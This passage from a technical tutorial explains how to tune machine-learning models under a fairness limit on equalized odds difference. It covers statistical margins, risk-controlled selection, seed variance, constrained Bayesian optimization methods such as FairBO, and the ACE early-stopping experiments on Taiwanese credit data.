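The simplest remedy is to set a lower threshold for tuning than for deployment. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, explain why some margin is necessary. When a limit reduces accuracy, an optimizer will produce a model whose measured gap equals the limit, so the true gap is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. They proved that, in large samples, the probability of meeting such a limit in the population approaches one half. Their proof concerns training with smoothly adjustable parameters. A tuner choosing from a finite pool will rarely land exactly on the limit, but selecting for accuracy still favors models close to it.

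The margin they recommend is a multiple z of the standard error:

tuning threshold = τ − z × standard error.

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645, so a standard error of 0.034 gives a margin of 0.056. The table applies this margin to the five hypothetical models from the first section. The standard error is assumed to be the same for all of them except E, the constant model, whose gap is always zero.

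| Limit at deployment | Limit during tuning | Winner without margin | Winner with margin | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 0.269 | A (0.86) | B (0.855) | 0.5 points |
| 0.25 | 0.194 | B (0.855) | C (0.84) | 1.5 points |
| 0.10 | 0.044 | D (0.82) | D (0.82) | none |
| 0.05 | below 0 | D (0.82) | E (0.76) | 6 points |

At a limit of 0.05, the margin is larger than the limit, so even a measured gap of zero would not give 95% confidence that the true gap is below 0.05. That leaves only E. To accept a measured gap of 0.03 under that limit, the lender would need about 1,560 repayers in the smaller group and 15,600 in the larger one.

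Xue and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset by training a logistic regression with limits of 0.01 to 0.05 on demographic parity difference. Without a margin, the trained models met the limit on test data about half the time. Raising that share to 95% increased the error rate by about two percentage points. EOD is harder to limit in one respect, because it contains two gaps. If both gaps are at their stricter limits and their errors are independent, 95% confidence that each is within its limit gives only about 90% confidence that both are.

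A margin calculated for one model also does not account for the tuner's choice among many models. The lender can use a larger z, but how much larger depends on how strongly the trials' errors are correlated.

### Checking the winner on fresh data

The lender can measure the winning model's gap on a separate calibration set. Like a test set, it plays no part in choosing the model, so the model's luck on the validation data doesn't affect the measurement. The measured gap still has sampling error, and taking its absolute value still biases it upward.

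Holding out a calibration set leaves less data for tuning. If the lender splits the 200 repayers in the smaller group evenly between validation and calibration, and does the same with the larger group, the standard error in each half rises from 0.034 to 0.048. Lévesque tuned classifiers on 118 datasets in 2018 and found that holding out an extra set for the final selection made the chosen models worse on new data, according to Schneider and colleagues.

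The check is also valid only for the first model tested. If that model fails and the lender tests the next models on the list until one passes, the calibration set has become a second validation set.

### Testing with a guarantee

A lender can test several candidates on one calibration set and still control the risk of a false pass. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, do this in five steps:

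1. Split the held-out data into a validation set and a calibration set.
2. Tune on the validation set, and keep only the configurations that no other tried configuration beats on one measure without losing on another.
3. Put these in order, from the one most likely to meet the limit to the least likely, still using only validation data.
4. Test them in that order on the calibration set, and stop at the first one that fails.
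5. Among those that passed, choose the one with the best score on the remaining objective.

Each test calculates how likely such a good calibration result would be if the configuration broke the limit. The configuration passes if that probability is below δ. The selected configuration then meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ over random draws of the calibration set. The procedure needs no further correction for the number of tests because their order is fixed in advance. It can approve a configuration that breaks the limit only if it approves the earliest such configuration on the list, which happens with probability at most δ.

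The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sampling error that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a limit on the average of a loss between 0 and 1, measured on m cases, the highest result that passes is

limit − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With a limit of 5% on the error rate, 5,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, a model passes only if its measured error is at most 3.5%. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use a somewhat tighter bound in practice. They also direct the tuner toward configurations just inside the passing range, to avoid spending trials on models that would fail or that sacrifice more than the limit requires.

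Their fairness experiment limited the error rate and minimized demographic parity difference, whereas the selection problem here limits EOD and minimizes error. The method can handle this if each test covers a gap between two rates. For cells of n₁ and n₂ people, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2). With 200 and 2,000 repayers and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.080, so under a limit of 0.10 the measured gap must be at most 0.020. A model with equal true rates would pass this test only 45% of the time. The bell-curve approximation needs a margin of 0.044 for the same confidence, and the same model would then pass 90% of the time. So when a group is small, a guarantee without assumptions often rejects models that meet the limit.

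If no configuration passes, the procedure returns none. This is inconvenient, but less misleading than returning the model that scored best by luck. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the calibration set, so it does not cover a lender that moves into a new market.

### Sample size and the margin to the limit

The amount of data needed depends on how close the best feasible model is to the limit. In *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (May 2026), Zhu, Wu and Zheng proved a lower bound on the number of samples any procedure needs to find the best policy when every subgroup must reach a minimum level of performance. The bound depends on how much the true averages would have to change before a different policy became the right answer.

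One such change is for the best policy to fall below the minimum in some subgroup. If it clears the minimum there by m, and outcomes follow a bell curve with variance σ², their result implies that the expected number of samples is at least

(2σ²/m²) × (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of a wrong answer. Halving the margin therefore quadruples this minimum. For a rate near 0.7 and δ = 0.1, a margin of 0.02 requires roughly 1,850 samples and a margin of 0.01 roughly 7,400.

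Competing policies that narrowly miss the limit can also increase the number of samples needed. In one simulation, Zhu and colleagues varied how far a strong but infeasible policy fell short of the minimum. Their algorithm needed about 440 samples on average at a shortfall of 1.2, about 520 at 0.3, and about 930 at 0.1. But if a policy close to the limit is clearly worse overall than a feasible one, the procedure can discard it without settling whether it is feasible. Similarly, a tuner doesn't need to use data to determine whether an inaccurate model has an EOD of 0.049 or 0.051.

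A case study with data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, shows how hard it can be to identify which policy meets a threshold when the margins are small. Zhu and colleagues required at least 83.3% of patients in each of two age groups to be alive and free of further stroke or major bleeding after 14 days. Giving neither aspirin nor heparin had the best overall result, 87.97% against 87.85% for aspirin alone, but only 82.5% of patients aged 80 or over had a good outcome. Aspirin alone reached 84.3% in that group and was the only policy that met the requirement. Both policies were within about one percentage point of the threshold in the older group. When the researchers repeatedly drew 6,000 patients from the trial records, their algorithm chose aspirin alone 73.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% when they sampled all the treatments and age groups evenly.

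These results concern a minimum for each subgroup, but an extension in the same work covers any closed set of allowed subgroup results. The extension applies to an EOD limit if the subgroups are the four cells, since accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of correct answers in them. The exact sample counts do not apply to tuning, because Zhu and colleagues draw new people for each policy, while a tuner can score every model on the same people.

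### Random seeds and data splits

Gaps depend on randomness in training as well as on which people are sampled, so the same configuration can produce models with quite different gaps. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times to predict income from US census data, with the same hyperparameters and the same split into training and test data. The average of the two equalized odds gaps varied widely between runs, while the F1 score, a measure of overall performance, barely changed. EOD is between one and two times this average. The spread persisted when they used three bias mitigation methods.

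Most of the spread between runs came from the order in which the network saw the training cases. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order and changed only the network's starting weights, the spread shrank sharply. The gap also jumped between consecutive passes through the data within a single run, long after accuracy had settled. They trace this to under-represented groups, for whom predictions changed most from one pass to the next. Variation within one run resembles variation between runs, so they suggest using a single run to estimate the spread when repeated training would take too much computation. The 2022 experiment with limits of 0.25 and 0.325 used three seeds, which is few for judging such a spread.

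The choice of training data also matters. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS reoffending data and compared their predictions for the same test cases. For about half of the people, two randomly chosen models agreed less than 70% of the time, meaning the models split about 82 to 19 or closer. For nearly a quarter, the models were almost evenly divided. Yet the average gaps in error rates were fairly small. They found that most standard fairness datasets looked close to fair once they took this variation into account, and they question whether earlier studies had much unfairness to correct.

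This is a good reason to distrust a fairness improvement measured on one trained model. It is less reassuring for a lender, which deploys a single model rather than the average of 101. Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and withholding an answer when the models disagree too much. That improved both consistency and accuracy in their experiments, but someone else then has to decide the withheld cases.

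Unlike sampling error, seed variation ends once a model is trained, and the model's true gap is then fixed for a given population. A lender can therefore train several seeds, keep one with a small gap and confirm it on fresh data. The confirmation applies only to that trained model. Developers often retrain the winning configuration on all the available data before deployment, which produces a new model with an unchecked gap. To keep the guarantee, the lender has to deploy the model it tested or set aside new data to test the retrained one.

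## Experiments with constrained Bayesian optimization

Random search picks each configuration without using earlier results, which wastes trials when the fairness threshold is tight. If 2% of configurations meet the limit, 50 random trials have a 36% chance of including none of them. Bayesian optimization uses earlier trials to predict which untried configurations are worth training, and researchers have adapted it to search under a limit.

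### Choosing the next trial

The tuner fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. Under a Gaussian process, similar configurations tend to have similar losses. For any untried configuration, the model predicts a loss μ with standard deviation σ, which is small near configurations already tried and larger far from them.

Suppose the tuner starts by assuming that losses average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the first configuration has a loss of 0.16. If a new configuration's loss has a correlation of ρ with the first one's, the prediction is

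μ = 0.20 + ρ(0.16 − 0.20), σ = 0.03 × √(1 − ρ²).

The tuner also needs a rule for choosing among candidates. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best loss so far, counting a worse result as zero. For a prediction that follows a bell curve, it equals

EI(x) = σ(zΦ(z) + φ(z)), where z = (best − μ)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, explain that expected improvement is large where the predicted loss is low or the uncertainty is high. Three candidates in the example illustrate this:

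| Correlation with the tried configuration | Predicted loss μ | Standard deviation σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.160 | 0.004 | 0.0015 |
| 0.80 | 0.168 | 0.018 | 0.0039 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

The tuner would train the middle candidate. The first is so similar to the configuration already tried that it is unlikely to do much better, and there is little evidence about how the third would perform. After each trial, the tuner updates the Gaussian process and chooses again.

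### Adding the fairness threshold

Under a fairness limit, a lower loss is an improvement only if the model is feasible. Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, fit a second Gaussian process to the constrained quantity, here the gap g, and count the improvement of any infeasible configuration as zero. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the expected value is a product:

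constrained EI(x) = EI(x) × P(g(x) ≤ τ), where P(g(x) ≤ τ) = Φ((τ − μ₉)/σ₉).

Here μ₉ and σ₉ are the predicted gap and its standard deviation, and "best" in the EI formula now means the lowest loss among feasible trials. Gelbart and colleagues published the same rule in the same year. Schonlau and colleagues had proposed it in 1998, according to *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015).

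Suppose candidate A has an expected improvement of 0.010 and a predicted EOD of 0.20 ± 0.05, and candidate B has an expected improvement of 0.006 and a predicted EOD of 0.10 ± 0.05.

| Threshold τ | A: chance of being feasible | A: constrained EI | B: chance of being feasible | B: constrained EI | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 16% | 0.0016 | 84% | 0.0050 | B |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.0084 | over 99% | 0.0060 | A |
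| 0.325 | 99% | 0.0099 | over 99% | 0.0060 | A |

The choice switches from B to A at a threshold of about 0.21. At 0.325 both candidates are almost certain to be feasible, so the rule gives nearly the same values as ordinary expected improvement. A constrained tuner therefore has a smaller advantage under a loose limit. The example keeps the two improvements fixed, but in a real search they also depend on τ, because a looser limit often allows a better model that the next trial has to beat.

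The independence assumption is questionable for fairness. If configurations that are more accurate than predicted also tend to be less fair than predicted, the product overestimates their value.

### Before the first feasible model

The tuner cannot compute expected improvement until some trial meets the limit, because there is no best feasible loss to improve on. Until then, Gelbart and colleagues ignore the loss and try the configuration most likely to be feasible. If that trial exceeds the limit, the estimated probability of feasibility drops for similar configurations, and the search moves elsewhere.

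In fairness tuning, unlike in many other problems, a feasible model is known before the search begins. A constant model meets any EOD limit and needs no training, so a lender can enter it as the first feasible result. The tuner can then use the full rule from the start, although it will initially compare candidates with a very poor model.

Infeasible trials also help, because they show how the gap varies across configurations. In one simulation by Gardner and colleagues, the feasible region was so small that none of 30 random trials landed in it, while constrained search used its infeasible trials to find the region. They also tuned an approximate method for finding similar cases, minimizing its running time under a limit on its error. On six of eight datasets, constrained search had a larger share of infeasible trials than random search, yet its average result was faster on all eight. The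 best settings were often close to the limit, so the tuner had to test both sides of it. The share of feasible trials is therefore a poor way to judge a constrained tuner.

A simpler approach is to record a terrible score for every infeasible trial and run ordinary Bayesian optimization. Gelbart and colleagues tried this on two tuning problems, and it did clearly worse than the constrained rule. The artificial scores create a sudden jump at the limit, which is hard to fit with a Gaussian process.

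### FairBO at limits of 0.05 and 0.15

Perrone and colleagues built the constrained rule into a system called FairBO and tested it on three datasets, Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. German Credit sorts borrowers into good and bad risks. The groups were men and women in Adult and German Credit, and white people and everyone else in COMPAS. The researchers tuned random forests, neural networks, linear classifiers and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. They compared FairBO with random search and ordinary Bayesian optimization across 100 trials, starting each search with five random configurations and repeating each experiment ten times.

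The main fairness limit was a demographic parity difference of 0.05. When tuning random forests on Adult, FairBO reached a good feasible model in about a fifth as many trials as random search. Perrone and colleagues call this model a local optimum, so a better one may exist. In a single run plotted in detail, ordinary Bayesian optimization kept trying accurate but unfair configurations and never found a feasible one. Random search found feasible models, but the best had an accuracy of about 0.763, no better than predicting the most common outcome for everyone.

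Loosening the limit to 0.15 raised the best feasible accuracy considerably on Adult and COMPAS and shrank FairBO's lead over the other two methods. Ordinary Bayesian optimization now found a feasible model in the plotted run, though a less accurate one than FairBO's. FairBO also kept its advantage under a limit of 0.05 on the gap in true positive rates. On COMPAS, that limit allowed higher accuracy than the same limit on demographic parity difference. A perfect classifier has no gap in true positive rates, but it has a demographic parity difference whenever the groups' actual outcome rates differ.

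FairBO's advantage does not seem to depend on using expected improvement to choose which hyperparameters to try next. When Perrone and colleagues used a rule based on information gain instead, FairBO performed about equally well at the 0.15 limit. The kind of model mattered more. At the 0.05 limit, tuning XGBoost produced more accurate models that met the limit than tuning random forests or neural networks did.

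All these results come from the validation data used for tuning, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The problem is most serious for German Credit, which has only 1,000 people, 300 of them in the validation set. Even if that set were half men and half women, a model that approves 70% of each group would have a standard error of about 0.053 on the difference in approval rates, which is larger than the limit. FairBO is therefore good at finding models with a small measured gap on German Credit, but the experiment gives little evidence that the true gaps are small.

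Amazon Science's *AWS releases code to help reduce bias in machine learning models* reports a test on the same dataset that compared local and foreign workers under an even tighter limit of 0.01. After 50 trials, the constrained tuner had found a more accurate feasible model than the ordinary tuner had. In a group of fewer than 100 people, changing one prediction moves the approval rate by more than 0.01, so a model can meet such a limit by chance.

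### Limits on both error-rate gaps

Equalized odds needs two limits, one on each error-rate gap. FairBO can fit a separate Gaussian process to each gap and multiply the probabilities that each is within its limit, again assuming independence. It can instead record only whether a trial met both limits, but this loses information, since gaps of 0.06 and 0.30 both count as failures. Gardner and colleagues point out that such yes-or-no records make it hard to predict where feasible configurations are before finding one.

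Perrone and colleagues added fairness limits one at a time while tuning random forests on Adult. They first required a false positive rate gap of at most 0.05, then added the same limit on the true positive rate gap, which together mean an EOD of at most 0.05, and finally on demographic parity difference. The selected models became fairer with each addition, with what they describe as a relatively small loss of accuracy. When they imposed all three limits on XGBoost, the loss of accuracy was slight.

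The third limit can be much more restrictive than the first two when groups have different shares of positive outcomes. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and a model has the same true and false positive rates for both. Its demographic parity difference is then

(0.30 − 0.10) × (TPR − FPR).

The demographic parity difference stays at or below 0.05 only if TPR − FPR is at most 0.25, compared with 1 for a perfect classifier. If the error rates can also differ by 0.05 between the groups, TPR − FPR can reach about 0.5. A lender that adds a demographic parity limit to an equalized odds limit may therefore rule out most of the accurate models, even if each limit looks moderate on its own.

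### FairBO against specialized methods

Perrone and colleagues also compared tuning alone with five bias mitigation methods, under a limit of 0.10 on demographic parity difference. For tuning alone, they used FairBO on an ordinary linear classifier. The table gives the validation error of the best feasible model.

| Method | How it works | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | Constrains fairness in training | 0.164 ± 0.010 | 0.185 ± 0.012 | 0.285 ± 0.009 |
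| FairBO | Tunes hyperparameters only | 0.175 ± 0.007 | 0.196 ± 0.005 | 0.307 ± 0.001 |
| SMOTE | Removes group membership and rebalances the data | 0.178 ± 0.005 | 0.206 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.002 |
| Zafar | Constrains fairness in training | 0.187 ± 0.001 | 0.272 ± 0.004 | 0.411 ± 0.063 |
| FERM preprocessing | Transforms the data before training | 0.228 ± 0.013 | 0.231 ± 0.015 | 0.343 ± 0.002 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Penalizes predictions that reveal the group | 0.237 ± 0.001 | 0.227 ± 0.008 | 0.327 ± 0.002 |

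FairBO came second on all three datasets, 1.1 percentage points behind FERM on Adult and German Credit and 2.2 points behind on COMPAS. Its lead over SMOTE on Adult is too small to mean much. Adversarial debiasing met the limit on Adult, but its error of 0.237 is what a model gets by predicting the most common outcome for everyone (1 − 0.763).

The comparison may slightly overstate FairBO's advantage. The other methods also had 100 trials each, but Perrone and colleagues tuned them by random search, so part of the difference may come from a better search. The methods that constrain training also tended to produce models fairer than the limit required, which can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. When the researchers used FairBO to tune two of these methods, it usually found good feasible settings in fewer trials than random search. FairBO also found better feasible models than two tuners that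 search for the whole trade-off curve, though a later test was less favourable to it.

### Why regularization affects fairness

Perrone and colleagues collected 1,000 random trials for each kind of model and dataset, then used a statistical method called fANOVA to estimate how much of the variation in demographic parity difference came from each hyperparameter.

The most important hyperparameters mostly controlled regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. These were the maximum tree depth for random forests, the strength of the penalty on large weights for linear classifiers, and either a similar penalty or the number of trees for XGBoost. For neural networks it was the learning rate, which acted as regularization because the number of passes through the data was fixed. Fixing the most important hyperparameter at its default value reduced the number of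 feasible models among 100 random trials on Adult. The results for the gap in true positive rates were similar.

Perrone and colleagues offer an explanation based on a linear classifier that gives group membership a weight of w. They assume that all other features have the same distribution in each group. Changing a person's group moves their score by w, which changes the decision only if the score was within w of the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the cut-off is 0, a weight of 0.2 changes the decision for 10% of people, and a weight of 0.1 for 5%. A stronger penalty shrinks w and so reduces the difference in approval rates. In real data, other features are often related to group membership, so their weights have to shrink too to reduce the difference.

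In the limit, the penalty drives all the weights to zero. The model then ignores its inputs and satisfies every fairness measure, like model E in the five-model pool. Tuning for fairness through regularization moves toward this constant model, so it makes sense to compare the selected model's accuracy with the constant model's. On Adult, FairBO's linear classifier has an error of 0.175, against 0.237 for the constant model.

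The argument is weaker for equalized odds. If a feature helps identify good applicants only in a small group, a stronger penalty may remove it and lower that group's true positive rate while barely changing the other group's. The gap between the two rates would then widen before it closed.

Two recent studies fit the broader finding that ordinary training choices affect fairness, although neither result came from a search under a fixed fairness limit. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) used the Adult dataset to tune an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate effects for each feature, with demographic parity difference as part of the objective. The tuned model relied less on sex, with little loss of accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used more than 10,000 GPU-hours to test mitigation methods for image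 and vision-language models. It found that the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, consistently affected the trade-off between fairness and performance.

### Newer constrained optimizers

For years the constrained rule had no proven rate of convergence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement*, supplied one. For a common type of very smooth Gaussian process, the difference between the best feasible loss found and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

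t^(−1/2) × (log t)^((d+1)/2),

where t is the number of trials and d the number of hyperparameters. With d = 4, as in FairBO's random forests, this expression only starts to fall after about 148 trials, so it describes long searches better than searches of 100 trials. The proof also assumes measurements without noise. A tuner that always uses the same validation set and random seed can satisfy this assumption, but the guarantee then covers the measured gap, which may differ from the true one.

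The proof also assumes that the search already has a feasible configuration. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (Ascia, Raponi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where finding one uses much of the budget. Its method, FuRBO, searches within a limited region that moves and changes size. *Trust Region Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Penalized Constraint Handling* (2026) explains that the region is centred on the best feasible point, or on the point that violates the limits least if none is feasible. The region expands when the search progresses and shrinks when progress slows. FuRBO consistently found feasible and good solutions faster on standard test functions and physics-inspired problems with 2 to 60 variables. FuRBO should be most useful for tight fairness limits, though in fairness tuning a constant model is already an easy starting point.

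Constrained Bayesian optimization can also work without a Gaussian process. *c-TPE* (Watanabe and Hutter, 2022) adapts a popular tuning method that estimates where good and bad configurations are concentrated, instead of predicting each one's score. The adapted method had the best average rank on 81 tuning problems with limits on quantities such as memory use. It is now available through OptunaHub, a collection of add-ons for the tuning library Optuna.

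Very tight limits can also cause a numerical problem. If the predicted EOD is 0.30 ± 0.005 and the limit is 0.05, the estimated chance of being feasible is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Many candidates may then have a value of exactly zero, and the tuner cannot tell which is closest to the limit. The usual remedy is to add logarithms instead of multiplying:

log EI(x) + log P(g(x) ≤ τ).

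This leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged and, with a suitable formula for the logarithms, avoids the rounding.

*Constraint-Bound Agnostic Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) uses this form in a tuner for users who do not yet know what limit they want. A lender unsure whether to require an EOD of 0.05 or 0.15 has a similar problem. The tuner trains a neural network that takes a threshold as input and returns a configuration. In each round it tests five of the network's suggestions, one each for the tightest and loosest thresholds in the range and three for thresholds in between. A penalty discourages the network from predicting a worse loss when the threshold loosens, which would contradict the nesting of feasible sets. After training, the network can suggest a configuration for any threshold in the range, and one further trial refines it. The method worked well on benchmark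 and engineering design problems.

A lender can get part of this benefit with the ordinary constrained rule. Trials from a search with a limit of 0.05 remain valid at 0.15, because each one recorded both a loss and a gap. The tuner can keep its two Gaussian processes, recalculate each candidate's chance of being feasible and continue the search. But the earlier search will have concentrated on models with small gaps, so predictions for the more accurate models that the looser limit allows may be quite uncertain at first.

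## Experiments comparing a hard and an easy threshold

Bayesian optimization chooses configurations carefully, but in its usual form it trains each one to the end, even if the model has a low score or a large gap from the start. Early stopping ends such trials partway and uses the time for others. Chen and colleagues added a fairness limit to early stopping in a method called ACE (adaptive constraint-aware early stopping). They tested it on the same data under a hard limit and an easy one, which directly measures what is lost by tightening the threshold.

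### Successive halving and ASHA

Some models improve in small steps, such as gradient-boosted models, which add one decision tree at a time. A tuner can save and score a version of such a model, called a checkpoint, after each tree. Successive halving uses these early scores to decide which configurations to train further. It trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best 1/c of them, trains those c times as long, and repeats.

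With c = 4, a tuner could train 64 models with one tree each, extend the best 16 to 4 trees, the best 4 of those to 16 trees, and the best one to 64. That takes 208 trees, compared with 4,096 for training every model to 64 trees. ASHA, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, is a version of successive halving for running several trials in parallel.

ASHA ranks trials only by the score it is optimizing, so it can drop a model that starts slowly but would have met the fairness limit, or keep training one that never will. Chen and colleagues show one example of each. In the first, ASHA stopped a trial almost immediately, while ACE let it run for 28 steps, close to its best stopping point at step 26. In the second, ASHA trained a model for 64 steps even though it broke the limit at every checkpoint. Chen and colleagues chose these trials as illustrations, so the examples do not show how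 often ASHA makes such mistakes.

### How often to check the gap

Computing EOD at every step would catch infeasible trials early, but each check takes time. Let r be the cost of one check divided by the cost of one training step, and let T be the number of steps in a full trial. The tuner checks every β steps, and each check ends the trial with probability p. A trial then consists of blocks of β steps, each followed by a check. The expected number of blocks is

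1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = (1 − (1 − p)^(T/β)) / p,

with T/β terms in the sum. Each block costs β + r, measured in training steps, so

expected cost = (β + r) × (1 − (1 − p)^(T/β)) / p.

Chen and colleagues proved that the cheapest interval is always either 1 or T. As β grows, the expected cost may rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise and then fall, but it never dips in the middle. Checking at every step is cheaper when

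r < (pT + (1 − p)^T − 1) / (1 − p − (1 − p)^T),

and checking only at the end is cheaper when r is above that value. For p = 0.5 and T = 16, the terms in (1 − p)^T are negligible, and the switch comes at r = (8 − 1)/0.5 = 14.

| Cost of a check, r | Check every step | Check every 4 steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11.3 | 18 |
| 14 | 30 | 33.8 | 30 |
| 24 | 50 | 52.5 | 40 |

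The value of r is not known in advance, so ACE starts with a single check scheduled for the end of training. It measures the compute used by checks and training steps during training, then switches to the interval that needs less compute. In the fairness experiment, a check took about 1.9 times as much compute as a training step, and ACE set the interval to one step for 87% of trials.

The theorem minimizes the computation used by a trial, which is different from finding the best model. The formula counts every early stop as a saving, whether or not the trial was promising. With p = 0.5 and a check after each of 16 steps, only one trial in 65,536 would remain after all the checks. ACE reduces this problem by ranking trials before it stops any, but the ranking does not affect the choice of interval. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the interval should also depend on how likely a trial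 is to be feasible.

### Which trials to stop

At each step, ACE puts the current model into one of three groups and ranks it against earlier results in the same group:

- Unchecked models, ranked by AUC.
- Models that meet the limit, also ranked by AUC.
- Models that violate the limit, ranked by how far their EOD exceeds it, with AUC used to break ties.

ACE stops the trial if it falls in the bottom 25% of its group. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and four violating models have EODs of 0.26, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. ACE stops the model at 0.45, even if it has the highest AUC, and lets the others continue because more training might bring them under the limit. Unlike a penalty on violations, this rule doesn't require a weight for trading AUC against EOD.

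The tolerance for violations helped. When Chen and colleagues stopped every trial at its first violation, the best feasible AUC under the hard limit fell from 85.38 to 84.94. (AUC is in percent throughout this section.) The exact setting of 25% mattered less, because results were fairly stable from 3% to 25%, although 50% lowered the AUC under the easy limit.

ACE also skips the fairness check when a model's AUC is no higher than that of the best feasible model so far, since the model cannot replace the best one at its current score. Skipping the check made almost no difference under the hard limit and raised the AUC by 0.10 points under the easy one.

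The grouping rule was designed for a single limit. EOD fits the rule because it combines two gaps into one number. However, this means ACE ranks a model with one gap of 0.30 the same as a model with two gaps of that size, although the first may be easier to bring under the limit.

### Results at 0.25 and 0.325

The data cover 30,000 credit card clients of a bank in Taiwan, and the task was to predict who would default the next month. A positive prediction here means default, the reverse of the earlier loan examples. This swaps the two gaps but leaves EOD unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained models on 70% of the clients and scored them on the other 9,000. They tuned eight hyperparameters of LightGBM, a library for gradient-boosted trees, and gave each search one hour. They repeated every search with three random seeds.

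Chen and colleagues proposed configurations with either random search, which ignored the fairness limit, or blend search, from the tuning library FLAML. Blend search combines a broad search with local searches around good configurations, and it can penalize trials that break the limit if it receives their EOD. ACE supplied the EOD to blend search. For ASHA and for tuning without early stopping, they tested blend search both with and without the EOD.

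| Search | Early stopping | Best feasible AUC, EOD ≤ 0.325 (easy) | Best feasible AUC, EOD ≤ 0.25 (hard) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | ACE | 85.89 ± 0.00 | 85.53 ± 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Blend, with EOD | ASHA | 85.81 ± 0.11 | 85.06 ± 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blend, with EOD | None | 85.83 ± 0.05 | 84.98 ± 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Blend, without EOD | None | 85.85 ± 0.03 | 84.95 ± 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Blend, without EOD | ASHA | 85.82 ± 0.08 | 82.88 ± 3.13 | 2.94 |
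| Random | ACE | 85.79 ± 0.07 | 85.38 ± 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Random | None | 85.71 ± 0.10 | 84.28 ± 0.45 | 1.43 |
| Random | ASHA | 85.77 ± 0.03 | 84.19 ± 0.35 | 1.58 |

(The two rows for blend search without early stopping may have swapped labels under the hard limit, judging by their reported running times. Their AUCs differ by only 0.03.)

All eight methods finished within 0.18 points of each other under the easy limit, compared with a range of 2.65 points under the hard limit. The choice of method therefore mattered much more under the hard limit, and a lender using the easy limit could have chosen almost any of them.

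The number of trials does not explain the differences. Under the hard limit, random search completed 37 trials in an hour without early stopping and about 3,500 with ASHA, which ends most trials after very few trees. ASHA's result was no better, while ACE ran about 280 trials and gained more than a point.

Much of ACE's advantage may come from checking more checkpoints of each model. Chen and colleagues ran a variant that checked each trial once, using the checkpoint with the highest AUC. Its AUC under the hard limit was 84.61, not far above the 84.28 of random search without early stopping. The highest-AUC checkpoint may break the limit while an earlier or later one meets it, so a single check can reject a trial that contains a usable model. Checking only once also gives the pruning rule less information, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A lender can still check more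 checkpoints with any tuner.

In another test with random search, ASHA reached 85.27 with ACE's grouping rule and 84.19 without it. The grouping therefore provided most of the improvement, even when ASHA kept its own widely spaced checks after 1, 4, 16, 64 steps and so on.

The ± figures measure only the spread between three runs. An AUC measured on 9,000 clients, about 22% of them defaulters, has a standard error of roughly half a point, which is more than ACE's drop of 0.36. Much of that error cancels if all the models are scored on the same clients, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than the AUCs. There was no separate test set, and ACE chose among many checkpoints from hundreds or thousands of trials, so the AUC of the model it chose is probably somewhat too high, and that model may exceed the limit on new clients.

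### Separating the limit's cost from the search's shortfall

The drops in the table range from 0.36 to 2.94 points, although every row used the same data, kind of model and two limits. The drop that the tighter limit makes unavoidable must be the same for every search method, so the differences come from how well each method searched.

Let V(τ) be the best AUC that any configuration in the search space can reach under the limit τ, and let s(τ) be the amount by which a search falls short of it. Then

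measured drop = [V(0.325) − V(0.25)] + [s(0.25) − s(0.325)].

The first bracket is the loss from tightening the limit, and the second is the extra shortfall of the search. V is unknown, but ACE with blend search found the best models under both limits, so its scores can be used to estimate V. By this estimate, tightening the limit lowers the score by 0.36 points. Random search without early stopping lost 1.43 points, of which 1.07 would be extra shortfall. ASHA with blend search and no EOD information lost 2.94 points, of which 2.58 would be extra shortfall.

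The true loss from the hard limit could be smaller or larger than the estimated 0.36 points, because ACE may also have missed better models. The loss is smaller if ACE fell further short under the hard limit, as the other methods seem to have done, and larger if it fell further short under the easy one.

The result of 82.88 ± 3.13 also depends heavily on luck. Two runs near 85 and one near 79 would produce about that average and spread. If that is what happened, the typical loss was less than a point, and one search went very badly. When Chen and colleagues gave blend search the EOD of each trial, ASHA's average rose to 85.06.

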